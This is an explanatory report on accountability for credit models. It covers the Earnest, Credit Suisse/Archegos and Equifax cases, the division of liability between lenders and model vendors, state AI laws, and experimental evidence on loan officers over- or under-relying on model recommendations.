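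The model was then a scorecard whose inputs and weights people had chosen. According to the state, Earnest later designed its model for new student loans, at least in part, to replicate the earlier refinancing decisions. If so, the underwriters' habits became part of a model that looked objective. The developers could be at fault for copying those decisions, but the managers had let staff make them without rules.

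Earnest's compliance officer was supposed to receive written certification that each new lending criterion complied with the company's fair-lending policy, but no employee ever sent one. The company also did not test its models for disparate impact. An internal auditor could easily notice missing paperwork of this kind.

Massachusetts held Earnest responsible and named no developer, underwriter or manager as at fault. The settlement also releases Earnest's employees and officers from the attorney general's civil claims over the same conduct. The money goes to the state, which can choose whether to use it to compensate borrowers. The settlement gives no estimate of how many people Earnest wrongly refused or overcharged.

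Earnest must appoint the head of an oversight team, test its models for unfair effects every year, and keep a list of them with the dates each was in use. For each application, it must store the inputs, the model's prediction, how staff used that prediction and, if it made the loan, whether the borrower fell behind. These are close to the records a bank needs to trace a loss or a wrong refusal, and they are more specific than anything SR 26-2 suggests to a large bank. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office said in its press release, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), that the settlement would put other lenders on notice.

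### The duty to explain a refusal

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that turns down an applicant to give specific reasons, and Regulation B, which implements the Act, sets out what the notice must contain. Neither makes an exception for complex models. The CFPB said so in a 2022 circular to the authorities that enforce consumer-finance law. The circular was only guidance, but the duty is part of the Act, so it would remain even if an agency withdrew all its guidance on algorithms.

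Earnest's alleged failures show how a lender can break this rule without an especially complex model. Employees who refused an applicant by hand picked one to three reasons from a drop-down menu. At various times the menu left out factors that the models used, such as the cohort default rate, the school's rank and the type of degree. If the real reason was missing, the employee chose another one. An applicant who lost points because of their college might have received a letter giving a different reason and tried to fix the wrong problem.

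Earnest later used a model to write the reasons automatically. It sometimes failed to produce a specific reason, and the application then went to an employee. The employee had to work out why the credit model had refused the applicant, and sign off on the answer, without being able to see how the model had reached its result. Whoever designed that process seems to be to blame.

Massachusetts required Earnest to use interpretable credit models and to be able to check every reason on every notice. SHAP explanations may not meet this requirement, because the main reason they identify can change from one run to the next. A lender should at least test whether its reasons are stable before putting them in a notice.

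Federal policy has shifted much more on disparate impact. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority, and in November 2025 the CFPB proposed removing disparate impact from Regulation B. Neither step affects lenders' duty to give reasons, and intentional discrimination remains illegal.

A state can still act on its own. Massachusetts based its claims against Earnest on the state's consumer-protection law, which bans unfair and deceptive practices. A narrower federal rule would weaken the allegations that depended on a breach of the federal Act. But the state also alleged that using the cohort default rate was unfair in itself, which doesn't depend on the federal definition. A state may therefore penalize a lender for using a model that a federal agency doesn't object to.

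### Credit Suisse and Archegos

Archegos managed the fortune of the New York investor Bill Hwang. It used swaps with Credit Suisse to bet on the shares of a few companies. The bank bought the shares and earned fees, while Archegos received the gains and had to cover the losses. This worked much like a loan to buy shares. Archegos put up collateral, called margin, in case it could not cover its losses. In March 2021 the shares fell, Archegos could not pay, and Credit Suisse lost what the margin did not cover.

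Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021), which a law firm prepared for a committee of the bank's directors, describes what the bank's two risk measures, each with its own limit, had shown. Potential exposure was an estimate of the most the bank could lose if the client defaulted, ignoring the worst 5% of outcomes. The other measure was the loss the bank would suffer in a set market scenario.

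| Date | Measure | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Potential exposure | $20 million | More than $200 million |
| 22 July 2020 | Loss in a market scenario | $250 million | $828 million |
| August 2020 | Potential exposure | $20 million | Almost $530 million |
| 1 September 2020 | Loss in a milder "bad week" scenario | $250 million | Nearly $500 million |

In January 2020, Credit Suisse changed how it calculated potential exposure, and its risk staff came to distrust the new figures for all clients. They therefore paid less attention when Archegos exceeded its potential exposure limit. Doubting a model can be sensible, but the scenario losses also indicated excessive risk.

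The business then argued for judging Archegos by the "bad week" instead of a severe crash. The independent risk department agreed, and Archegos exceeded the limit anyway. In early 2021, the bank cut its internal credit rating for Archegos and raised both limits, to $50 million and $500 million. This was like a consumer lender downgrading an applicant and then lowering the cut-off so that the applicant still passed. FINMA's *Archegos* (2023), the Swiss financial regulator's account of the case, criticises these increases because they made the breaches smaller while the actual risk grew.

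Margin was the other safeguard. In 2019 the bank had agreed to cut the margin rate on Archegos's swaps from an average of 20% to 7.5%. The dollar amount was fixed at the start of each swap, so it covered a smaller percentage of the position as the shares rose. For example, $7.5 million of margin is 7.5% of a $100 million position, but only 6% if the shares rise to $125 million.

In February 2021, the bank's software engineers calculated that applying the rules already used for Archegos's other account to its swaps would require $3 billion more margin. The head of the business's own risk unit, a former salesman who had looked after Archegos, asked for looser rules that would require about $1.3 billion. The investigators found no evidence that he had told the independent risk department about the higher figure. On 8 March, a committee that included senior executives decided to move Archegos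 to stricter terms and to ask for $250 million if that made no progress.

Archegos ignored the proposal and asked for money back. Between 11 and 19 March, Credit Suisse paid it $2.4 billion. The contract entitled Archegos to the money, but it also allowed the bank to raise the required margin at three days' notice. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority found no evidence that the bank had considered doing so (*Final Notice*, 2023). Archegos defaulted on 26 March.

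#### Who knew?

Junior staff warned their managers. The credit analyst who covered Archegos complained that a salesperson was running the unit meant to control the risk, and that the unit had lost the people who would push back. The analyst's supervisor agreed, but both accepted assurances that things were improving. Risk staff in London listed drawbacks to temporarily raising one limit, but the senior managers who approved the increase the same day never saw the list. Credit Suisse had lost $214 million on a different fund in March 2020 and created a committee in response, which met to discuss Archegos twice, almost six months apart.

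Credit Suisse's investment-banking chief and its group chief risk officer said they first heard of Archegos on 24 March, two days before the default. Hetzner (2021), in *Credit Suisse report into $5.5 billion Archegos loss*, quotes the chief executive, Thomas Gottstein, as saying, "I was not even aware of the existence of Archegos." The investigators wrote that the global head of equities and the investment bank's chief risk officer had known of the persistent breaches and set no deadlines for ending them. Hetzner's summary of the findings as blaming mainly "foot soldiers" is therefore too lenient on their managers.

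The Federal Reserve's order, quoted in Investment Executive's *UBS sanctioned for Credit Suisse's Archegos failures*, similarly cited "repeated escalation of red flags by staff to multiple levels of management". FINMA did not treat the top executives' ignorance as an excuse for the bank. Credit Suisse's position with Archegos had reached $24 billion, more than half of the group's equity, and FINMA faulted the bank for having no rule that would have brought it to the executive board's attention.

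#### Who paid?

In July 2023 the Federal Reserve fined Credit Suisse $268.5 million (Federal Reserve, 2023). The Prudential Regulation Authority fined it £87 million, reduced from £124 million because the bank settled early. Together the fines came to about $387 million, or 7% of the loss. UBS, which had taken over the failing bank the month before, had to pay them. FINMA ordered UBS to limit its exposure to individual clients and, before deciding certain employees' bonuses, to have a control function assess the risks they had taken. The Federal Reserve ended its cease-and-desist order in May 2026 (Federal Reserve, 2026).

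Credit Suisse had already disciplined 23 of its staff, dismissing nine of them and taking back or cancelling about $70 million in pay, Bloomberg reported. That sum was little more than 1% of the loss. The investigators had found no fraud or ill intent among the employees, who were punished for poor judgement.

Arbitrators later sided in part with one of the dismissed bankers. Ryan Nelson, who had jointly run the Credit Suisse unit that dealt with Archegos, sought more than $100 million from the bank. The panel awarded him about $590,000 in 2024 without giving reasons, according to Bloomberg's *Credit Suisse Banker Was Awarded $590,000 Over Archegos Firing*. The panel also recommended that his official record state that the bank had dismissed him "not for cause".

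In February 2026 another arbitration panel awarded Paul Galietto, a dismissed senior executive, $8.7 million. The bank had relied on the law firm's report to cancel his deferred pay. The arbitrators found that the report "was not independently produced" and that the bank had acted in bad faith (Financial Planning, *Broker blamed for Archegos losses wins $9M from UBS, Credit Suisse*). Galietto's lawyer argued that the directors had wanted to blame him instead of themselves.

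The award doesn't overturn the report's facts, such as the size of the breaches, which regulators also relied on. But it weakens the report as evidence of how much blame each executive deserved, because the directors who commissioned it had an interest in the answer. A bank's findings are more likely to survive a legal challenge if the people who make them have no stake in the result.

The borrower, Hwang, received the heaviest punishment. A US court sentenced him to 18 years in prison for misleading the banks, and the judge largely barred the defence from blaming the banks' poor risk management. Regulators still fined Credit Suisse for failing to control a risk that its own measures had shown.

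### Who was punished, and for what?

| | Wells Fargo | Earnest | Credit Suisse |
|---|---|---|---|
| What failed | A calculation in a decision tool | Untested inputs, unrecorded overrides and inaccurate reasons, as alleged | The response to risk measures |
| Who was harmed | 870 customers, of whom about 545 lost their homes | Applicants; number not stated | The bank, which lost $5.5 billion |
| Main reason for the penalty | Weak controls and slow repair | Failure to prevent unfair treatment | Ignoring warnings |
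| Regulators' penalty | $250 million in 2021, and part of a larger CFPB order in 2022 | $2.5 million | About $387 million |
| Individuals | None named in the 2021 orders | None named | Employer disciplined 23; FINMA opened a case against one former manager, whom it did not name |

The regulators in these cases did not punish a mistake in a formula alone. They took up Wells Fargo's wrong fee as part of years of poor controls, and Credit Suisse's doubtful exposure figures mattered less than the decision to disregard them. In the example, this is bad for the manager who kept lending to the self-employed after the June warning, and better for the developer whose training data contained too few self-employed people.

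Regulators mostly left it to employers to punish their staff. Only Credit Suisse is known to have punished a group of employees over the failure, and it was also the only one of the three lenders whose own money was at stake. With just three cases, this may be a coincidence, but a bank clearly has more reason to find the culprit when it has lost billions than when the harm falls on people it refused.

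Records also affected who could be blamed. Credit Suisse kept emails, committee minutes and a history of every limit, so its investigators could reconstruct who knew what and when. Earnest had no established way of recording its underwriters' exceptions, so Massachusetts would have had little evidence to hold an individual underwriter responsible for a particular refusal, even if it had wanted to.

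## Can the lender pass the loss or the blame to the model's vendor?

The bank in the example bought its credit model from a vendor. US supervisors will hold the bank responsible even if the model was wrong. The bank can usually recover only a small part of its loss from the vendor, because vendors limit their liability by contract and the law gives lenders few ways around those limits.

### Why does the bank stay responsible?

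In June 2023 the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the OCC issued joint guidance on banks' dealings with outside companies. It replaced each agency's earlier guidance, according to the law firm Hunton's summary, *Interagency Guidance for Bank Risk Management of Third-Party Relationships*. The agencies start from the principle that a bank keeps its duties to operate safely and obey the law when it hires someone else to do the work (Federal Register, *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships*, 2023).

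There are practical reasons to keep the responsibility with the bank. Supervisors examine the bank, and it holds the deposits at risk. It also chooses the vendor and decides which applicants to score. If it could shed its responsibility by signing a contract, it would have a reason to buy the cheapest model and ask few questions. Many vendors also could not absorb the losses.

The agencies expect a bank to manage the vendor relationship at every stage, from planning and background checks through contract negotiation and monitoring to its end. They expect more care over critical activities, such as those that could seriously hurt customers or the bank's finances. In the example, somebody should have asked before signing whether the vendor had experience with self-employed borrowers, and someone else should have compared the vendor's forecasts with results afterwards. SR 26-2, the 2026 guidance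 on model risk, also leaves the bank responsible for understanding, validating and monitoring a model it buys.

A small bank may have little power to negotiate with a large vendor. The agencies acknowledged this but still expected the bank to understand the risk it was accepting. It could look for another supplier, do the work itself or negotiate jointly with other banks. An examiner would therefore be unlikely to excuse a bank for signing a bad contract because the vendor offered no other.

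### What can the contract give back?

A warranty is a promise that something is true. Software vendors commonly warrant that their product will work substantially as its documentation describes, but refuse to warrant that its predictions will be accurate. If the documentation said the vendor had tested the model on self-employed borrowers when it hadn't, the bank would have a good claim. If the model forecast a default rate of 4% and the actual rate was 7%, the vendor would not normally be in breach.

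In a published outline of its promises, Upstart says it may have to buy back a loan or compensate its holder if someone stole the borrower's identity, if the loan did not match what Upstart had stated about it, or if the loan broke lending law. The outline does not list ordinary default. Upstart paid $35.6 million under these promises in the first half of 2026, about 0.2% of the $17.0 billion of loans that its lending partners and outside investors held at the end of June.

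An indemnity is a promise to cover claims by outsiders. It could help if refused applicants sued the bank for discrimination, but it would not cover the bank's own bad loans unless its wording included them.

Most disputes are over two other clauses. A liability cap limits what the vendor will pay, often to one year's fees. The other excludes "consequential" damages, losses that follow indirectly from the vendor's failure. The vendor will argue that loan losses are consequential because they depend on what the bank did with the scores. If a court agrees, the bank may recover only part of its fees. In the 2023 guidance, the agencies advised banks to consider whether a cap was in proportion to what they could lose.

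Audit rights let the bank inspect the vendor's tests and records. They don't compensate the bank for a loss, but without them the bank may not see proof of the vendor's mistake until a lawsuit forces the vendor to disclose it.

A bank can also lose a valid claim by suing too late. The Uniform Commercial Code, a model law on the sale of goods that US courts have often applied to packaged software, gives a buyer four years from delivery to sue and lets the parties shorten this to one. Defaults can take two years to appear, so with a one-year limit the bank could lose its right to sue before it knew the model had failed.

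### $3.6 million against a $400,000 cap

Suppose the bank pays its vendor $400,000 a year, and the contract caps damages at one year's fees. Even if the vendor admitted causing the entire $3.6 million excess loss, the bank would recover 11% of it and bear the other $3.2 million.

The economy and the overrides, not the vendor, caused half of the loss. The vendor's share of the other half, the $1.8 million lost on loans to the self-employed, depends on who proposed using this model to lend to them.

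| What happened | Vendor's share of the $1.8 million | Recovery without a cap | Recovery with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank extended the model to the self-employed on its own | None | $0 | $0 |
| The vendor's documentation was vague about whom the model suited | 10% | $180,000 | $180,000 |
| The vendor recommended the use and the bank did not check | 50% | $900,000 | $400,000 |
| The vendor hid failed tests on the self-employed | 100% | $1.8 million | $400,000, or $1.8 million if the cap fails |

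The percentages are assumptions, and the table applies only if the contract doesn't exclude loan losses altogether. In the first two rows, the cap makes no difference because the bank's own part in the loss limits what it can recover. In the third row, raising the cap to three years' fees would let the bank recover another $500,000.

US courts generally don't let a company use a cap to limit what it owes for its own fraud, which is why the last row has two answers. It is less certain whether a cap holds when the company was grossly negligent. In *Sommer v. Federal Signal* (1992), a case about a fire-alarm company that ignored an alarm, New York's highest court held that a grossly negligent company cannot rely on a clause that excuses it entirely or limits damages to a nominal sum. A vendor would argue that a $400,000 cap is not nominal and so still applies.

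A lawsuit with experts on both sides could cost the bank much of the $400,000 it hoped to win. If the vendor wants to keep the bank as a customer, a private discount on next year's fees is presumably more likely. That would help explain why such disputes rarely become public.

### Can the bank sue outside the contract?

The lender could instead sue the vendor for negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care. Many US states restrict such claims through the economic loss rule, under which a business that has suffered only financial loss, without injury or property damage, must rely on its contract. Courts reason that the two companies could have agreed on who would bear the loss, and that a negligence claim would let the buyer escape terms it had accepted in exchange for a lower price. A bad loan is a purely financial loss, so the rule closely fits the example.

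Negligent misrepresentation is an exception. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of US law, a business that carelessly gives others false information to guide their transactions can be liable for the financial loss of those who justifiably relied on it. This might apply to a vendor that wrongly told the bank its model had performed well on the self-employed. States differ on how far the exception reaches, and in many contracts the buyer declares that it did not rely on anything outside the written agreement.

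Under agency law, a bank could also argue that the vendor was its agent, acting on its behalf and under its control. Agents owe a duty of reasonable care, so the bank could claim that the vendor breached that duty. But the bank would then have to answer to applicants for what its agent did. Vendors' contracts usually say the vendor is not an agent, though courts also consider who controlled the work.

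In July 2024, in *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California let a job applicant pursue a claim that Workday, a software company, was subject to discrimination law as an agent of the employers that used its screening tools. In lending, anyone who regularly takes part in credit decisions, including setting the terms, can count as a creditor under Regulation B. A company that licenses a model and never sees an application is probably not a creditor, while one that runs the whole approval process is much closer to being one.

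### Equifax's wrong scores

The best-documented vendor failure in US consumer credit is a coding error at Equifax, one of the three large US credit bureaus. The error began on 17 March 2022, when Equifax changed the code on a server that calculated scores, and lasted until 8 April. According to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2025), some models began to measure time from a fixed date instead of the current one. This distorted inputs such as whether a person had ever been 60 days late on a credit card. Scoring formulas such as FICO's worked as designed but used the wrong data. Equifax also sold some of the wrong inputs directly, so other companies' models may have produced wrong scores as well.

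Equifax counted more than 600,000 people who received scores at least 10 points too low, and 139,000 whose scores dropped by 25 points or more. With the cut-offs of 700 and 600 in FinRegLab's illustration, a score 10 points too low would have sent an applicant who deserved 705 to further analysis and automatically refused one who deserved 605, even if the lender's staff had followed their policy perfectly.

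In January 2025 the CFPB found that Equifax had broken the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires credit bureaus to follow reasonable procedures to make their reports as accurate as possible. It also found that Equifax had engaged in an unfair practice by putting test code into a live system. Equifax neither admitted nor denied the findings. The CFPB's *Equifax Inc. and Equifax Information Services LLC* sets a $15 million penalty that also covers years of poor handling of consumers' disputes, so it is unknown how much of the penalty was for the scoring error.

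States collected less. New York settled for $725,000 over about 76,000 residents, according to law firm Orrick's *New York AG obtains $725K settlement from CRA* (2025). Pennsylvania received $470,000 plus $15,000 in costs for an estimated 51,000 people, NewtownPANow (2024) reported. Both sums come to less than $10 a person.

Consumers sued Equifax in August 2022. In September 2023 Judge Leigh Martin May dismissed their negligence claim because Equifax owed them no duty of care under Georgia law. She allowed their claim that Equifax had wilfully broken the Fair Credit Reporting Act to proceed (Maatman, Riley and McCormack, *FCRA Class Action Survives Equifax's Motion To Dismiss*). Equifax had argued that it could not have been reckless because it was already replacing the old system. The judge thought the replacement suggested that Equifax knew the system was out of date. This is a problem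 for any vendor or bank that plans to fix a weak model, because the plan is also a record that somebody knew about the weakness.

Equifax agreed to pay $100 million to settle. The court gave preliminary approval on 17 August 2026, and the money covers about four million people, lawyers' fees and other costs, according to Orrick's *Court grants preliminary approval of $100M FCRA class settlement* (2026). That is $25 per person before fees and costs if everyone claims, but claimants will probably get more because many people never file. The final hearing is on 22 January 2027, according to *Landmark $100 Million Settlement Reached in Equifax Credit Score Misreporting Class Action*, a page by DiCello Levitt, one of the consumers' law firms. Equifax still denies any wrongdoing, as The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Atlanta’s Equifax to pay $100M after miscalculating credit scores* (2026) reported,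 and no court has decided whether it broke the Act.

Equifax told lenders about the error, they compensated affected customers, and Equifax covered the cost, according to WHEC's *Consumer Alert*, a television station's report on the New York settlement. No lender appears to have publicly sued Equifax for its own losses. The Act would not have helped a lender do so, because it makes credit bureaus liable to consumers, not to lenders. A bank that lent too cheaply because a score was too high would have to rely on its contract with the bureau.

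Even consumers can use the Act against only some vendors. In *Zabriskie v. Federal National Mortgage Association* (2019), a couple complained that underwriting software from Fannie Mae, the government-backed mortgage company, had wrongly treated an earlier sale of their home as a foreclosure. A federal appeals court held that Fannie Mae was not a consumer reporting agency, because it had only licensed a tool that lenders ran themselves. A vendor that sells scoring software may therefore owe applicants no duty of accuracy under the Act, although one that supplies the scores itself can.

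### Upstart's shareholders

Investors sued Upstart over its model. The first complaint, filed in May 2022, alleged that Upstart had not told investors that the model could not adequately account for economic conditions such as changes in interest rates. The plaintiffs said that, as a result, fewer applicants were taking loans and Upstart was likely to fund some loans with its own money. The Stanford Securities Class Action Clearinghouse records that the plaintiffs withdrew the complaint that July. A related case continued in federal court in Ohio.

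In September 2023 the Ohio judge let some claims about the model proceed and rejected others, as Bloomberg Government's *Lending Platform Upstart Loses Bid to Escape Investors’ AI Suit* (2023) reported. The judge certified the case as a class action in March 2025. The plaintiffs have since brought back Third Point, an early Upstart investor that the judge had dismissed from the case, and Third Point has again asked to be dismissed. When Upstart reported on the second quarter of 2026, the judge had not scheduled a hearing on that request, and there had been no trial and no finding on whether the statements were false. Upstart considers the claims meritless.

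A second suit makes almost the opposite complaint. In April 2026 a shareholder, Anthony Dunn, alleged that Upstart had calibrated a newer version of its model, Model 22, too conservatively. He claimed that it overreacted to bad economic signals and approved too few borrowers (Bloomberg Government, *Lending Platform Upstart Sued Again Over AI Performance on Risks*, 2026). Upstart itself had blamed the model for a disappointing quarter, and its shares fell about 10% on the news (The D&O Diary, a blog on directors' liability, *Lending Platform Hit with AI-Related Securities Suit*, 2026).

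Securities law therefore punishes a vendor for misleading its investors about a model, whether the model is too strict or too lenient. It offers no remedy to a bank that lost money on the loans unless the bank also owned the vendor's shares.

Institutional investors bought most of the loans made in 2021 and 2022, the period at the centre of the first suit. Banks and credit unions kept a smaller share, and Upstart held the least. Upstart's holdings grew quickly in early 2022, to about $600 million, which alarmed shareholders. In June 2026, partners and investors still held most of the loans, with $17.0 billion compared with Upstart's $1.1 billion, or about 6% of the total. When loans performed poorly, the buyers bore most of the credit losses, while Upstart lost fees and its shareholders lost money as the share price fell.

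Upstart now invests some of its own money alongside its loan buyers. In June 2026 it held $546 million in "beneficial interests", stakes whose value depends on how loans perform. This gives the buyers something that a $400,000 cap does not, because Upstart's stakes lose value when the model is too optimistic, even if nobody proves fault.

### Can regulators punish the vendor directly?

The Bank Service Company Act of 1962 lets federal regulators examine work that an outside company does for a bank as if the bank were doing it on its own premises. The Act covers bookkeeping, statistical and similar functions, which probably include credit scoring. A bank must notify its regulator within 30 days of signing the contract or of the service starting.

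Regulators can examine a bank's vendor more easily than they can punish it. The Bank Service Company Act applies the enforcement powers in section 8 of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act to service companies that banks own. An independent vendor can usually be fined only if it counts as an institution-affiliated party, and a merely careless contractor does not.

Regulators seldom act directly against vendors. In April 2011, after the mortgage crisis, the Federal Reserve and other regulators issued orders against Lender Processing Services, whose staff had improperly signed foreclosure documents, and against MERSCORP, which ran a national register of mortgages. ServiceLink, the successor to Lender Processing Services, paid a $65 million penalty in 2017. In 2013, regulators reached a formal agreement with Jack Henry, which processes transactions for many small banks, after Hurricane Sandy knocked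 out one of its sites in New Jersey.

These actions dealt with false paperwork and a flooded site, not credit models, and an examiner could establish the failures without arguing about the economy. A case based on a forecast that missed by three percentage points would be much harder to build, especially if the vendor had warned its customers about the model's limits.

### State laws on developers and users

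Some states have tried to divide the duties in advance. Colorado was first, with a 2024 act that would have imposed a duty of reasonable care on both the developers of high-risk AI systems and the companies that used them. The state repealed it before it took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed a narrower replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026, and it applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, according to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

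Colorado's new law covers automated technology that materially influences important decisions about people, including lending. Companies must tell consumers about the technology, explain unfavourable results, let them correct wrong data and offer meaningful human review. The law drops the old act's conditional exemptions for some federally regulated companies, so more lenders now fall under the state's rules, according to *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) on the law-firm blog Consumer Finance Monitor. It also drops the old act's duty of care. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

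The changes to liability matter most for vendors. According to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*, Colorado's old AI act made developers and users jointly and severally liable, while the new one uses comparative fault. If a biased model costs applicants $1 million and the vendor was 30% at fault, joint and several liability would let the applicants collect the whole $1 million from either company. Under comparative fault, the vendor would owe $300,000 and the lender $700,000, and if the vendor were bankrupt, the applicants would go without its share.

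A developer is also liable only for uses that it intended, marketed or agreed to by contract. If the vendor in the example had sold its model for assessing people with permanent jobs, it would not be liable under this rule for unfair refusals of self-employed applicants. A vendor that had advertised the model for "all borrowers" would have a weaker defense, so its sales brochures could become evidence.

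In Colorado, AI developers and users cannot shift responsibility for discrimination claims by contract, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). A vendor's promise to indemnify a bank for the bank's own discrimination might therefore be unenforceable there.

Colorado's law could take effect in January before anyone can enforce it. The AI company xAI has challenged the law in court, and the state agreed not to enforce it until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction, according to LawFuel. xAI does not have to make that request until Colorado has finished writing detailed regulations. The federal government might still try to override the law.

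Texas also regulates developers and users, under a law in force since January 2026. It bans AI built or used with the intent to discriminate, but treats a federally insured bank as compliant with that ban if it follows banking law. In 2025, Virginia's legislature passed a bill similar to Colorado's first act, but the governor vetoed it. None of these laws would help the bank recover its $3.6 million, because they protect the people a model is used to assess, not the companies that buy it.

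### Can insurance cover the loss?

A bank generally can't insure itself against ordinary bad loans. The standard policy for US banks, the financial institution bond, covers losses from causes such as employee theft and forgery, but not from loans that borrowers simply fail to repay. The bank's best hope is the vendor's insurance, usually an errors and omissions policy, which covers professional mistakes.

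A vendor's insurance can cover a large part of a settlement. Equifax expected its insurers to pay $60 million of its $100 million settlement. But such a policy pays only what the vendor legally owes. In the example, even if the vendor had $10 million of cover, its insurer would pay no more than the $400,000 cap. A bank that asks for proof of insurance should therefore also ask for a cap high enough to let it collect on that insurance.

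Insurers have begun to exclude AI from some policies. Since January 2026 they have been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI to general liability policies, using wording from Verisk, which drafts forms for the US insurance industry. These exclusions will rarely affect a conventional credit model, such as one built with gradient-boosted trees, because it is not generative AI and because general liability policies cover injury, property damage and harms such as libel, not loan losses. The exclusions could matter more when a lender's chatbot defames an applicant.

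A wider exclusion from the insurer W. R. Berkley is more worrying for lenders. It is meant for policies covering professional mistakes and directors' liability, and it applies to almost any use of AI. A vendor that accepted it might have no insurance to cover its promises, and its bank customers might not find out until they made a claim. By contrast, the reinsurer Munich Re sells cover for AI that performs worse than its maker promised. This is closer to what the bank needs, but the vendor first has to promise a level of performance.

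### Should vendors bear more of the loss?

The best argument for shifting losses to vendors is that they know more. Suppose 40 small lenders use the same model and have each made 20 loans to self-employed people. The model forecasts that 4% will default, but the true rate is 12.5%. Each lender would expect about one default and would typically see two or three. Even if the forecast were right, a lender would see two or more nearly one time in five, so it can't conclude much. A vendor that collected all the lenders' results would expect 32 defaults among the 800 loans and see about 100. If borrowers default independently, as assumed earlier, that is about 12 standard errors too many. Even allowing for a bad economy, the vendor would have good reason to investigate.

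The vendor can also compare self-employed borrowers with other borrowers at the same lenders over the same months. A single bank lacks this benchmark for separating the model's errors from the effects of the economy. The vendor knows how it built the model, details it may refuse to disclose, and it can correct an error once for all 40 lenders. If its liability is capped at a year's fees, it has too little reason to look for errors.

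Vendors can reply that they don't choose the borrowers, the cut-off or the interest rate. In the example, the bank's use of the model on a new group did the most damage. If the vendor paid for such mistakes, it would be insuring decisions it did not make, and banks would have less reason to be careful. Banks also earn interest for taking credit risk, whereas this vendor earns $400,000 a year for a model that supports $200 million of loans.

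Selling the same model to many lenders gives a vendor its information, but it also means one error can bring claims from all of them. If 50 banks each lost $1.8 million that way, a vendor with annual revenue of $20 million would owe $90 million without the cap. It would go bankrupt, and the banks would collect little. With the cap, it would owe $20 million, still a full year's revenue. Unlimited liability would probably drive out small vendors and leave lenders fewer models to choose from, which would make shared errors more likely.

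If an error of that size had a 5% chance of happening each year, full protection would cost at least $90,000 per bank, raising the fee by more than a fifth. Some banks would reasonably prefer the cheaper contract. But to choose sensibly, a bank needs to know roughly how likely the error is, and the vendor is better placed to know that.

This suggests making vendors responsible for failing to pass on what they knew, and leaving the ordinary credit risk with the lender. The bank in the example made its loans to the self-employed evenly over the year. If the vendor had seen other lenders' self-employed borrowers defaulting and had warned the bank by the end of March, the bank could have avoided three-quarters of those loans and about $1.35 million of the excess loss. Tripling the liability cap would have let the bank recover at most another $800,000, and only after a dispute.

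## Do loan officers defer too much to model recommendations?

A vendor facing a complaint about bad recommendations can reply that the bank's loan officers should have caught them. Researchers have found that officers often reject good recommendations, and that they improve on a model mainly when they know something about the borrower that the model doesn't. There is much less evidence that officers accept bad recommendations too easily, partly because few studies could have detected this.

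### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Loan officers over-rely on a model when they follow its wrong recommendations, and under-rely on it when they reject its right ones. One cause of over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite having evidence that it is wrong. Under-reliance can come from algorithm aversion, the tendency to discount a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement.

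Only repayment shows which recommendations were wrong, and a single loan shows very little, so researchers have to count results over many decisions.

The share of recommendations that loan officers follow does not show whether they defer too much or too little. Suppose a model is right about 80 of 100 applications, and two officers each follow 80 of its recommendations. One could follow all 80 correct recommendations, while the other follows 60 correct ones and all 20 wrong ones.

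| | Officer A | Officer B |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations followed | 80 of 80 | 60 of 80 |
| Wrong recommendations followed | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Agreement with the model | 80% | 80% |
| Right decisions | 100 | 60 |

Let c be the share of all cases in which an officer corrects a wrong recommendation, and s the share in which the officer spoils a right one. Then

agreement rate = 1 − (c + s)

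officer's accuracy = model's accuracy + (c − s)

The agreement rate depends on how often an officer overrides the model, but the officer's value to the bank depends on how many more of those overrides are right than wrong. If approving a bad loan costs the bank as much as denying a good one, an officer improves on the model only by being right in more than half of the disagreements.

In lending, wrongly approving a loan costs far more than wrongly refusing one. Suppose the bank in the example earns $1,500 on each personal loan that a borrower repays and loses $12,000 on each default. Approving people the model would refuse is then profitable only if more than eight in nine of them (about 89%) repay. Of the 500 low-side overrides in the example, 425 borrowers (85%) repaid, so the overrides lost the bank money even though the officers were right about most of these people.

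### A test in which officers had nothing to add

*Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025) describes an online experiment in late 2024 with 149 US loan officers, underwriters and loan processors, who had an average of 12 years' experience. Each judged 50 simplified versions of real applications to Home Credit, an international lender. The researchers knew which borrowers had repaid on time, and paid participants 10 cents for each correct approval or refusal. No one received a loan based on these decisions.

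Dreyfuss and Hoong also trained a machine-learning model on Home Credit's records and gave it everything the participants could see. Participants judged ten applications in each of five conditions, in random order.

| What participants saw besides the application | Right decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 68% |
| The model's estimate of the chance of repayment, from 0 to 100 | 70% |
| Only whether the estimate was above or below 30 | 69% |
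| Only whether it was above or below 50 | 74% |
| Only whether it was above or below 70 | 67% |

Approving everyone would have been right 66% of the time, and always following the model would have been right 82% of the time. The two-point gain from showing the full estimate could have been chance. Even the best group was eight points less accurate than the model, so its members overrode more right recommendations than wrong ones. They might, for example, have corrected the model in 5% of cases and wrongly overridden it in 13%.

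Participants under-relied on the model, giving too much weight to their own reading of the application even though the model had already used all the same facts.

People decided better with less information, possibly because of how they combined the model's estimate with their own. Suppose an officer thinks an applicant has a 45% chance of repaying, and the model's estimate is 52%. An officer who averages the two gets 48.5% and refuses the loan. If the officer learns only that the model's estimate is above 50%, it could be anything from 51% to 100%. If the officer takes 75% as typical, the average becomes 60%, and the applicant gets the loan, as the model recommends.

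The method can also make some decisions worse. An officer who puts the chance at 20% would approve after seeing an estimate of 90, because the average of the two is 55%, but would refuse after being told only that the estimate was "above 50". In the experiment, the method still improved decisions overall, mostly by leading participants to approve creditworthy applicants they would otherwise have refused.

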